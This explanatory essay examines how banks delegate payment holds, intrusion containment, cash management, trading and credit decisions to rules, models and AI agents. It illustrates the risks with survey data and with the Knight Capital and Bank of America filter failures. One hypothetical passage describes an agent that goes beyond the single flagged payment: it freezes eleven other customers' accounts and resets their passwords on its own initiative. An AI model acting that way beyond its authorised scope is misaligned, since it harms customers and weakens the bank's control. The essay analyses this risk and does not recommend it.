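# Delegating critical operational decisions to autonomous AI in banks: speed, error and accountability

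## What it means for a bank to delegate a decision to a machine

Banks constantly make operational decisions, such as whether to release a payment, freeze an account, disconnect a server from the network or move cash to cover the day's settlements. Software has made many of these decisions for decades. Banks are now beginning to give some of them to AI agents, which are systems, usually built around a language model, that plan steps towards a goal and carry them out with software tools. A bank delegates a decision to either kind of system when it authorises the system to act without a person approving each action.

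Suppose that at 2:40 a.m. someone logs in to a customer's account, adds a new payee and sends it £4,800. The bank's fraud system holds the payment and texts the customer. No employee will see the payment until the fraud team arrives at eight. If a thief logged in, the hold has saved the customer's money. If it was the customer, abroad and paying the deposit on a flat, the hold is a false alarm, meaning a protective action against something harmless, and the customer may lose the flat. In both cases, people at the bank made their decision months earlier, when they allowed the system to hold payments without asking anyone.

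An operational decision is critical if its failure could seriously harm customers, the bank or the financial system. British rules on operational resilience, a bank's ability to keep working through breakdowns and attacks, offer a way to find such decisions. Each bank must identify its important business services, those whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the stability of the bank or the financial system, and set a limit on the disruption it could tolerate in each. A retail bank would find it hard to justify leaving payments off the list. In its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, suggests more robust practices where AI serves "critical (or material) functions".

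These rules apply to services, and holding a single transfer doesn't interrupt a service. But the authority to hold transfers covers every customer, and if the system held every transfer on payday, the bank's payments service would stop. Whether a delegated decision is critical therefore depends much more on everything the system could do before somebody stops it than on the size of the typical case. A system can also do serious harm without disrupting a service. If a fraud system fails to stop transfers of stolen money, customers lose their savings while the payments service runs normally.

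### Four degrees of authority

A bank can give the same fraud system more or less authority over the same payment:

1. The system recommends. It flags the transfer, and an employee decides whether to hold it and places the hold.
2. The system acts after approval. It prepares the hold, which takes effect once an employee agrees.
3. The system acts unless a person vetoes in time. It announces the hold, which takes effect in five minutes if no employee cancels it.
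4. The system acts and reports afterwards. The fraud team reads about the hold in the morning.

When the system recommends a decision or waits for approval, there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves each decision before it takes effect. If that person is asleep, nothing happens. Delegation begins when the bank replaces the approval with a veto, because a decision such as a hold then takes effect unless someone stops it, even if the employee is asleep. The software hardly changes.

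A veto puts the human on the loop, meaning the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A system that acts and reports afterwards may also have a human on the loop, if somebody reads the reports in time to undo the action. That is usually possible with a hold, since the bank can lift it at eight o'clock and most customers will only be annoyed. It is usually too late to undo an instant payment by then, because the recipient may have emptied the account. The bank's procedures may well describe the fraud team as on the loop for the £4,800, but nobody was on shift before eight to watch or intervene.

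A bank can delegate decisions to different degrees within one system or line of business. At Tangerine, a Canadian digital bank, AI makes more than 90% of decisions in fields such as retail credit with very little human involvement, according to remarks by the bank's head of credit risk that IT-Online reported. He said the bank deliberately keeps a human in the loop for high-risk portfolios and will do so until it has more confidence in the technology.

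The *Mills Review* of July 2026, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes firms in general moving the same way, from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke in November of a "new age of delegation". But according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he also pointed out that delegation is old, and so is the risk that whoever receives the authority will pursue something other than what the principal wanted. Banks have long had this problem with traders.

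### Rules, models and agents

How much a bank delegates also depends on how much the system can do that its designers did not specify. A fixed rule can do very little of this. For the rule "hold any transfer above £2,000 to a payee added less than an hour ago", the designers specified both the condition and the action. The rule can still have unwelcome results, because they did not foresee every payment that would meet the condition, but it will only ever hold transfers that fit the description.

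A predictive model replaces the written condition with a learned one. The designers supply past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and training adjusts the model's parameters until it reliably reproduces those labels. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) calls this family classical machine learning and lists fraud scoring, credit underwriting and liquidity forecasting among its common uses. The designers choose the data, the outcome to predict and the score above which the bank holds a payment. Training determines which combinations of hour, amount, device and payee produce a high score, and the designers may struggle to explain one afterwards. The response to a high score is still fixed, so a payment the model wrongly flags can only be held.

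An agent starts from a goal, such as containing suspected account takeovers. Under the Cambridge definition, it breaks the goal into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools such as databases, observes the results and revises its approach. On the night in question, an agent might hold the £4,800, discover that eleven other customers had paid the same recipient that week, freeze their accounts as well and reset their passwords, although no one had specified that sequence in advance. This might stop a fraud, or it might lock eleven tenants out of their accounts because they paid the same landlord. The bank therefore delegates to an agent the choice of what to do about suspicious payments, in addition to the choice of which payments to stop, which it also delegates to a predictive model.

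It is harder for a bank to know what it is delegating to an agent than to a model. The bank can run last year's payments through a model and count the mistakes. An agent is harder to test this way because each action it takes changes the situation it faces next, and last year's records do not show how others would have responded to those actions. The bank can still decide in advance which tools the agent may use and on which accounts.

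None of this determines how much authority a system has. A one-line rule may have the power to stop every payment in the bank, while an elaborate agent only drafts memos for an analyst. The bank has delegated more to the rule, even though people who worry about autonomous AI tend to picture the agent.

### How far delegation has gone

The most useful figures come from Britain, where regulators asked how much authority firms gave AI as well as whether they used it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey run jointly with the FCA. It drew 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and others, and 105 of these firms completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 had deployed agents. Firms could report several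 uses: 80% had agents for decision support, 46% had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement.

The 46% figure deserves at least as much attention as the 2% that press coverage emphasised. An agent that executes actions within predefined rules may well do so without anyone approving each one. That would be full delegation over a narrow field, too narrow for the "broad autonomy" row. The British figures are therefore compatible with nearly half of these firms having delegated something to an agent, though probably something minor in most cases. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types, and no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate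 payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the next year.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the Financial Times. This seems to conflict with the Financial Stability Board's list of current uses of AI in capital markets, which includes algorithmic and high-frequency trading. The most likely explanation is that many people in finance now use "AI" to mean language models and agents, and no longer count older automatic systems.

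Other surveys report much higher numbers. In the Cambridge survey, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026, 52% of firms had adopted agents. But the survey counts pilots as adoption, and an agent in a pilot may have no authority over anything. According to CNA's report on the FSB's consultation, 23% of respondents had gone beyond piloting and 29% were still piloting. The sample was also mostly fintechs (203 of 352 firms), and 57% of fintechs had adopted agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. Of all the firms, 129 had fewer than 50 employees and only 19 had more than 50,000. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond.

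A survey in Hong Kong gives some support to the figure for traditional institutions. The securities regulator there questioned 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. Six of them (30%) used agents in their operations and another five (25%) were piloting them, with varying degrees of autonomy, the Hong Kong outlet 香港01 reported in *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

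The figure furthest from the British 2% comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body. In June 2026 it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reported. So about 58% of all the firms surveyed had given agents autonomy. But if "autonomy" includes acting within predefined rules, the comparable British figure is at least 46%, and most of the gap disappears.

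FT Longitude, a research arm of the Financial Times, surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey and have an interest in the answers, since both sell technology to banks that expect to automate. Ten per cent of the executives said that AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks. A quarter expected this within two years and 76% within five. The question covered AI of every kind, so a credit-scoring model could count even if the bank used no AI agents, and it concerned lending and risk rather than payments or network security. The 10% figure is more reliable because it describes the present. The 76% is a forecast, and it is better evidence of how much executives want automation than of what banks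 will do. Among the reasons for holding back, 79% cited distrust of their data and 77% cited regulation or compliance, neither of which is an objection in principle to letting a machine decide.

American banks sound more hesitant. The American Bankers Association surveyed banks and interviewed community bank leaders, and found that they prioritise low-risk uses that support human judgement, such as document review and compliance testing, over customer-facing or autonomous decisions. The association's own summary, ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (March 2026), gives no sample size or percentages, so it doesn't show how widespread this preference is. It also reports that bankers consider traditional AI relatively mature, but see generative AI, which produces text and other content, as at an early stage and in need of tight control.

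The Financial Stability Board likewise finds banks more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in the front office, the part of the bank that deals with clients and markets. But it describes them as progressing rapidly in operational functions and risk management, including fraud detection. Most critical operational decisions are made in those areas, so banks' caution about lending and trading offers little reassurance about whether a person or a machine is holding payments at night.

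The weakness of all these percentages is that they mostly count firms, so a firm with one coding assistant counts for as much as a bank that scores every payment in the country's largest retail network. In the British survey, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of high-materiality systems, as Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes. Other figures count systems. In the regulators' 2024 survey, before agents were widespread, 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). When decisions are counted, as at Tangerine, the figure can reach 90% in a single line of business. No survey has yet counted the critical operational decisions that take effect before anyone at a bank has seen them.

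Survey results on AI governance differ widely because writing a policy is easier than putting it into practice. In Britain 94% of firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, yet only 18% of FT Longitude's executives said that their banks had fully operational, embedded governance for AI models. Only around half of the British firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic review of their systems, and 19% of FT Longitude's banks tracked in real time whether their models' accuracy was drifting. Some 42% lacked defined kill switches, which halt a model once it crosses preset limits. Of the executives, 63% would accept a less transparent model if it performed better than one they could explain.

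A supplier, rather than the bank, often built the system. Suppliers provided 53% of the systems that British firms rated highly material. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and contractual arrangements for these systems. When firms had developed a system themselves, 77% relied on deep technical understanding of it, compared with 24% for systems from suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin.

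## How much time each decision leaves for a person

Nobody at the bank could approve the hold on the £4,800 at 2:40 a.m., because the fraud team was in bed. The bank could solve that problem by paying for a night shift, but a night shift would not help with decisions that must be made before anyone could finish reading an alert. The time between when a decision is needed and when it is too late to matter is its time budget.

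When banks say they delegate decisions to AI for speed, they can mean three different things. A person may be too slow to make the decision in time. A person may be fast enough, but have only minutes because an attacker sets the pace. Or there may be plenty of time, but a faster answer wins business or saves staff costs. In the third case the bank could choose to be slower, so anyone judging a delegation needs to know which reason applies.

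### Authorising or blocking a payment

When a customer taps a card, the terminal sends the transaction details over the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software checks that the card is valid and that the account can cover the amount. A model then scores the transaction for fraud, a rule compares the score with a threshold, and the bank sends back an approval or refusal. PYMNTS's *Banks Shift AI From Chatbots to Autonomous Money Movement* reports that the decision takes under 200 milliseconds. The article does not make clear where this figure comes from, but an employee would need about 20 seconds, a hundred times as long, to do anything useful.

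People still do a lot of work on card payments, but they do it before or after each payment is approved or refused. They choose the threshold for refusing a payment, look into refusals that customers complain about, and change the rules when a new kind of fraud appears.

Instant transfers leave slightly more time. The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 gives banks ten seconds to get an instant euro transfer into the recipient's account, at any hour of any day. In that time the sender's bank must check the balance, score the transfer for fraud, set the money aside and send the payment message, and the recipient's bank must accept it and credit the account. An employee watching a screen constantly might manage to press a button in that time, but could not call the customer or look up the recipient.

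With both cards and instant transfers, a person doesn't have time to decide before the money leaves. But a bank can let the system make the quick decision to stop a payment, and a person can then take longer to decide whether to let it through. Where the rules don't allow a hold, the system can refuse the payment, and the customer can order it again after speaking to the bank.

### Containing a cyber intrusion

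Intruders usually get into one employee's account or laptop first, then move through the network to the computer they want. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time between first access and the move to another system the breakout time. It is a reasonable estimate of how long a bank has to contain an intrusion, because after breakout the bank may have to isolate dozens of machines instead of one.

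The *2026 Global Threat Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025. That was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

CrowdStrike's 27-second record covers only the move from one system to the next, and the company does not claim that an AI made it. In TechRadar's *Banks need to rethink resilience for the speed of an AI attack*, the chief executive of the payments company RS2 overstates the figure by presenting it as the record for an AI system carrying out a multistep attack. A bank that planned for 27 seconds would have to automate every first response, but with 29 minutes, an analyst on shift could make many of them if they knew about the intrusion from the start.

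The time is counted from when the intruder gets in, which is often before the analyst knows about it. Some intrusions are also much faster than average. CrowdStrike reports that in one case in 2025, data began leaving the victim's network within four minutes of first access. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, published in August, describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. None of these figures is specific to banks, and CrowdStrike has an interest in the conclusion that people are too slow because it sells fast automated defences.

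In a typical automated response, sensors on laptops and servers continuously send records of logins, program launches and network connections to a central system. Rules and models pick out suspicious combinations, such as an accounts clerk's login from a new country followed by a search for administrator passwords. Within seconds, the system can disable the login, end its open sessions and cut the laptop off from everything except the security team's tools. An analyst then reads the report and can restore access.

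The analyst may have information that the system lacks, such as that the clerk is travelling or that the server about to go offline handles the day's settlements. This information matters more now that intruders so often use stolen logins. CrowdStrike says that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malicious software. An intruder with a real password can look much like an employee having an unusual day, so a system that acts quickly enough to stop intruders will sometimes lock out employees.

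Unlike isolating a laptop, which inconveniences one person, shutting down a banking service affects everyone who uses it. On 2 December 2026 ING's chief technology officer, Daniele Tonella, told Bloomberg TV that the Dutch bank shuts services down at the first sign of trouble: "we immediately turn down systems". He said that ING always considers an intrusion a greater risk than losing a service for a few hours, according to PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026). His reported remarks do not establish whether a program turns the systems down or a duty manager does so under standing instructions. Either way, ING has set its priority in advance, so nobody has to debate it during an attack.

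At BRED Banque Populaire, a French bank with 1.7 million customers, people appear to have made the decision to close the website and app after the bank detected an attack on 1 December. Journal du Net's *La BRED suspend ses services en ligne après une attaque informatique* (2026), citing the news site Numerama, reports that the bank, not the attackers, closed them, to prevent fraudulent transactions. In a statement quoted in Causeur's *Cyberattaques contre les banques*, BRED says that its departments activated the security procedures as soon as they detected the attack. Hürriyet Daily News' *French bank hit by cyberattack* (2026) also credits the bank's teams. Software may have raised the alarm or carried out some of the steps, but none of these accounts mentions an automatic shutdown.

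Clubic's *Identité et IBAN de clients volés lors d'une cyberattaque contre la BRED* reports that the bank suspended transfers and payments made through its app but kept cards, salaries and scheduled direct debits working. Shopkeepers who wanted to pay a supplier through the app had to wait. The bank announced a gradual reopening, apparently the following evening, so the suspension lasted longer than Tonella's "few hours". BRED had found no fraudulent transactions, and the shutdown may have prevented some, but it came too late to stop the thieves from taking identity data on up to 3% of its customers.

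Praveen Raina, head of operations and technology at the Singaporean bank OCBC, thinks reaction time matters as much as prevention (Ang, 2026, *For banks, a breach is now a matter of when, not if*). OCBC uses AI in its defences because people cannot respond as fast as AI agents attack, according to UA.News' summary of the interview, *OCBC technology chief says cyberattacks are a matter of time*. The summary also reports that South Korean regulators have recorded 40 incidents at 37 financial companies since September, and that researchers linked the September attacks to Artex, an AI tool that automates intrusions.

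Raina's argument is persuasive for the first response, such as cutting off a laptop, when a delay of a few minutes can let the intruder spread. It is less persuasive for closing an entire online bank. BRED says its staff did that without waiting for a machine and chose which services to keep running.

### Ordering payments and holding cash during the day

Banks send each other large payments through real-time gross settlement systems, such as CHAPS in Britain, which settle each payment individually in money held at the central bank. A bank gets this money by pledging collateral and by reusing what other banks pay it. Its cash manager decides how much to secure at the start of the day and when to release each payment. Securing too much wastes money, because the bank could use the collateral for something else. If the bank secures too little, its payments queue up, and if many banks do so,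 payments can stall across the whole system.

Some payments have strict deadlines, but many can wait for hours. Software already releases small, non-urgent payments by fixed rules, while people handle the harder choices. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a language model could help with those harder choices. They gave OpenAI's o3 model invented situations, asked what it would do as cash manager, and ran each question ten times in separate sessions.

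| Situation | Usual answer | Reasoning time | Runs with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 available; two $1 payments waiting; an urgent $10 payment possible next period | Hold both payments | 5 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available; payments of $1 and $2 waiting; 90% chance of receiving $2; 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period | Send $1, hold $2 | 10 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| Cash costs 1.5% to secure; $5 to pay now; 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period; 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period | Secure $5 | 55 seconds | 8 of 10 |

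Consistent answers can still be wrong, and Aldasoro and Desai themselves call the decision to send $1 and hold $2 "not fully optimal". If the expected $2 arrives, the bank could have sent the $2 payment instead and still had $10 for the urgent one. If it does not arrive, the bank is $1 short for the urgent payment after sending $1, or $2 short after sending $2. Sending only $1 therefore risked a shortfall that sending nothing would have avoided, and still left the larger payment waiting.

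In the first experiment, Aldasoro and Desai varied the chance of the urgent payment from 50% down to 0.1%. The model held both small payments in all ten runs even when the chance was 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. They read this as a clear precautionary motive, but it could equally mean that the odds had little effect on the model's choice. Delaying two payments because of a 0.5% chance makes sense only if missing the urgent payment would be extremely costly, and the question gave no costs.

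In the third experiment, the model reached a good answer despite a flawed calculation. In its printed reasoning, it considered the case in which both expected receipts failed and put the chance of having to borrow at 0.00045. But one missing receipt is enough to leave the bank $5 short if the urgent payment comes. The chance of this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, which is about forty times the model's figure. Securing $5 is still the cheaper choice, because another $5 would cost 7.5 cents, while the shortfall it prevents would cost just over 22 cents and occur less than 2% of the time. With less favourable numbers, the same mistake could have led to the wrong decision.

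Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode fill in an online multiple-choice form by itself. It finished in one go and tended to ask for a person when something looked like fraud, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million. This is encouraging, but filling in a form is much easier than running a treasury. The experiments involved no real money, no other banks reacting to the model's choices and no human cash managers for comparison.

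Aldasoro and Desai warn that AI cash-management systems may fail in a liquidity crisis unlike anything in their data, and that staff may lose the skill to take over. A person can recognise that a sudden political event has changed which incoming payments the bank can count on. The two authors want a human in the loop for high-stakes decisions. In their working paper, they nonetheless suggest that "routine cash-management tasks could be automated". In the journal version, they say more cautiously that general-purpose models "may assist" with routine decisions.

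A 55-second delay would be too long at a till, but it hardly matters for a payment that can wait until the afternoon. A cash manager who needs five minutes is also fast enough for that payment. Except for payments with tight deadlines, the reasons to delegate this work are lower costs and better use of cash, and a bank shouldn't present delegation as necessary.

### Pricing and hedging trades

Suppose a company asks its bank for a price to exchange €10 million for dollars. The pricing system takes the current market rate and adds a margin that depends on the customer, the amount and how much the market is moving. It may also adjust the price to attract trades that would reduce the bank's existing position. If the company accepts, the bank holds euros that it may not want. The system can keep them for a while in case another customer wants them, or hedge by selling them in the market once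 the position passes a limit.

Currency prices in electronic trading can change many times a second. If a bank leaves an old price standing, a faster trader will take it at the bank's expense. The bank sends prices continuously to thousands of customers, so no dealer can check each one. Hedging can allow more time, depending on how quickly the position could lose money. A dealer might have perhaps seconds in a panic, or most of a day for a small position in a calm market. For a very large or unusual trade, the customer may be willing to wait while a dealer works out a price by hand.

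Dealers can use information that the market price does not yet reflect. They may know that a central bank is about to make an announcement, or suspect that a customer has much more to sell. They can widen the margins or stop quoting, and can do so in advance for thousands of prices at once.

Once a bank decides to quote prices continuously, a person doesn't have time to make each pricing decision. The bank makes that choice to win business. It could instead offer fewer prices or wider margins, though it would lose some trades to rivals.

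Little of this speed comes from language models. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two fleets of language-model agents, not run by banks, that managed real capital for six months. They showed no skill at predicting which way prices would move. A two-line instruction to close each position at a preset gain or loss beat every discretionary exit policy in the study. The agents' results depended heavily on settings outside the model. A slider fixed how much they borrowed relative to their capital, even though market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. One combination of settings accounted for 62% of forced liquidations.

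The findings may not apply to banks, which trade with customers and can make money without predicting prices. But the findings give a bank little reason to replace a fast rule with a slower agent, and good reason to examine closely the settings people choose beforehand.

### Approving credit

Lending decisions usually leave the most time. A mortgage takes weeks to arrange, and American law generally gives a lender thirty days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. The lender gathers information on income, debts and past repayments, and a model estimates how likely the applicant is to default. According to the Financial Stability Board, these models include decision trees and neural networks, which banks may build themselves or get from suppliers. A rule then approves applicants below one risk threshold, refuses those above another and sends the rest to an underwriter,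 an employee who assesses loans.

A mortgage underwriter normally has days to make a decision, which is ample time for a person to look into an application. The underwriter can ask why an applicant's income stopped for three months and accept that she was on maternity leave, or phone an employer about a payslip that looks forged. Delay can still harm applicants, since a buyer who waits too long for a mortgage may lose the house.

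ING's mortgage business shows that a bank can speed up a decision without delegating it. Its AI agents extract information from the applicant's documents and run checks for back-office employees. In Computer Weekly's *How ING reaps benefits of centralising AI*, Marco Li Mandri, ING's head of advanced analytics strategy, said that the system "will not replace the human" but would give each employee something like a small team. He expected it to shorten approval times considerably. If collecting and checking documents causes most of the delay, automating that work may bring most of the speed gain while an employee still makes the final decision.

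Some loans, such as those a shop offers at checkout, need a decision in seconds, but the lender set that time limit when it designed the product. Even Tangerine, a heavily automated lender, can take longer over some applications because it keeps people involved in its high-risk portfolios.

### Which deadlines a bank can move

A bank can't spend five minutes on each card payment without soon losing its card business. It also can't control how fast an attacker moves, but it can put more barriers between the attacker and its important systems. Tonella said that ING is concentrating on segregating its systems, which makes an attack harder, and he accepted that this might delay new features. If a stolen login opens only one small system, an analyst has longer to react before the intruder reaches anything important. The time available to contain an attack therefore depends partly on how the bank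 built its network.

When a bank delegates a decision to AI to win business or save staff costs, it chooses the deadline itself. Approving loans quickly and running a treasury with fewer people are legitimate aims, and customers may benefit from both. A bank that is slower than its rivals can also lose money. But if the system makes a serious mistake, the bank has to show that the gain was worth the risk, because it cannot claim that a person had no time to decide.

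Governments can also extend deadlines, as Britain's has for suspicious payments. Most British transfers arrive within seconds, but the law generally requires only that they arrive by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to take longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. They must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and may delay the payment only for as long as they need to make enquiries, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The bank then has up to three more days, and the regulations set out how it must tell the payer, according to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). The FCA gives the total as four business days.

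The rule targets authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves. Suppose a caller pretending to work for the bank had persuaded the customer to send the £4,800 early on a Monday. The bank would have until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds for suspicion, and until the end of Friday at the latest to pay or refuse. The UK government's stated purpose in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* was to give banks time to contact the customer or others involved. Software would still have to place the hold at 2:40 a.m., before the money left, but the fraud team could handle everything after that. The rule also delays honest customers' payments if they look suspicious, and four days may be too long for someone paying a deposit on a flat.

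Singapore requires banks to delay certain actions even when nothing looks suspicious. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, banks must impose a twelve-hour cooling-off period after a customer activates a digital security token, the software on a phone that authorises transactions. During that period, nobody can use the account for high-risk actions such as adding a payee or raising a transfer limit. The bank must also send an alert when the token is activated, so a customer whose details have been stolen has twelve hours to notice and call the bank. Honest customers with new phones also have to wait, but the bank doesn't need a person or a machine to distinguish them from thieves.

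## How a fast error grows and what past failures cost

Whether a bank delegates a decision because people are too slow or because they are too expensive, it needs to know how much damage the system could do before anyone stops it. Four numbers give a rough estimate:

loss ≈ actions per second × share that are wrong × average loss per wrong action × seconds until the system stops

The last number is the time to stop. It runs from the system's first wrong action until a person or another program halts it.

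Suppose a fraud system assesses 50 payments a second and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs the bank or a customer £20 on average, so losses grow by £10 a second. If an engineer halts the system after ten minutes, the losses total £6,000. If the fault starts at 2:40 a.m. and nobody checks the system until 8 a.m., they reach £192,000. An employee with the same error rate who assessed one payment a minute would have caused £64 in losses over the same period.

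Halting a system prevents new mistakes but doesn't undo old ones. Some, such as instant payments to a thief, are usually permanent, and even reversible ones keep doing harm until someone reverses them. A customer whose account was wrongly frozen may wait weeks to get it back after the bank has switched off the system that froze it.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are spread out or happen all at once. Suppose one system gets 1% of payments wrong every day, and another makes no mistakes for 99 days and then gets every payment wrong on the hundredth because a supplier changed a date format. Both have an error rate of 1%, but the bank can deal with the first system's complaints as they come in, while the second does a hundred days' damage in one. Software is prone to the second kind of failure because every copy of a program has the same flaw, whereas employees rarely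 all make the same mistake at once.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker, not a bank, and the software that failed was an ordinary order router, which split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

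The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares they wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if Knight had replaced the old code on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

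On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not send that information to the router.

Knight had almost an hour and a half's warning of the error. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that described it as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

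Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where each one had come from.

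By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion more. On average, it added almost $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, and at that pace it would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second. No one watching a screen could have responded in time to prevent that, but a program that compared the position with the limit might have. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

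Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they took the natural step of removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and orders arriving at those servers then started Power Peg too. Removing new code helps only if that code is at fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading even before the team found the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

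Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, though that average is only a guide because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Its mistaken orders were probably pushing prices up when it bought and down when it sold, so later trades are likely to have cost it more than earlier ones.

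Ten months earlier, in October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly left test data in use following a weekend exercise and the system generated price quotes from it on Monday morning. Knight fixed that system but did not check more broadly whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC found that a simple second check of the new code's installation could have averted the August loss. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

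### Bank of America's fraud filter, 2020–2021

Knight noticed its error within minutes because it was losing its own money. Bank of America relied on its fraud filter for more than eight months, while its customers bore most of the cost of the filter's errors.

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits for 12 American states on prepaid debit cards. Cardholders could file a claim if someone stole their money, and the bank had to investigate it. Claims surged in the summer of 2020, and many were false. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) acknowledges in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* that thieves were stealing from genuine claimants, while criminals who had obtained benefits by fraud were also filing false claims to get more. The bank had good reason to look for a faster way to sort the claims.

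Until 28 September 2020, staff investigating a claim might compare the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home, look at cash-machine footage or call the customer. The bank then began running every claim through an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim matched any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the card account, according to the CFPB's consent order, *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* (2022). Like Knight, the bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

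The freezes were meant to protect public money from criminals, but they also cut honest cardholders off from the benefits in their accounts. The bank would not accept new deposits, so these cardholders could not get further payments either. They went weeks and sometimes months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some lost their car or their home.

Getting an account unfrozen was also very hard. Californians generally had to prove their identity again to the state's employment department, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1% of calls. Bank of America had not told the department about the filter beforehand. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that came through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media and reached its executives. Everyone else spent hours on the phone. Banks usually learn about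 false alarms from complaints, so making it difficult to complain also made it harder for the bank to find out how often the filter was wrong.

The bank was quicker to correct the opposite mistake. Between 4 October and 2 December 2020, a fault left accounts unfrozen after the filter had flagged them. The bank noticed and froze most of them around 17 December. It kept freezing accounts on the filter's results alone until 17 March 2021, when it switched to a milder block that customers could lift by verifying their identity with the bank. On 8 June, it stopped relying only on the filter to reject claims. The CFPB does not explain why the missed freezes got attention sooner, but the bank had a financial reason to care about them, since it lost money by paying false claims and saved the refund at the customer's expense when it rejected genuine ones.

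The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims that its staff had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only if the customer asked it to reconsider.

The bank had enough time for people to decide these claims, but too few investigators. American law gave it ten business days to investigate a claim, and usually 45 days in all if it credited the customer's account in the meantime. According to an internal presentation in September 2020, establishing fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". An automatic freeze might have been reasonable as a stopgap while someone looked into a suspicious account, but the bank used the filter in place of an investigation.

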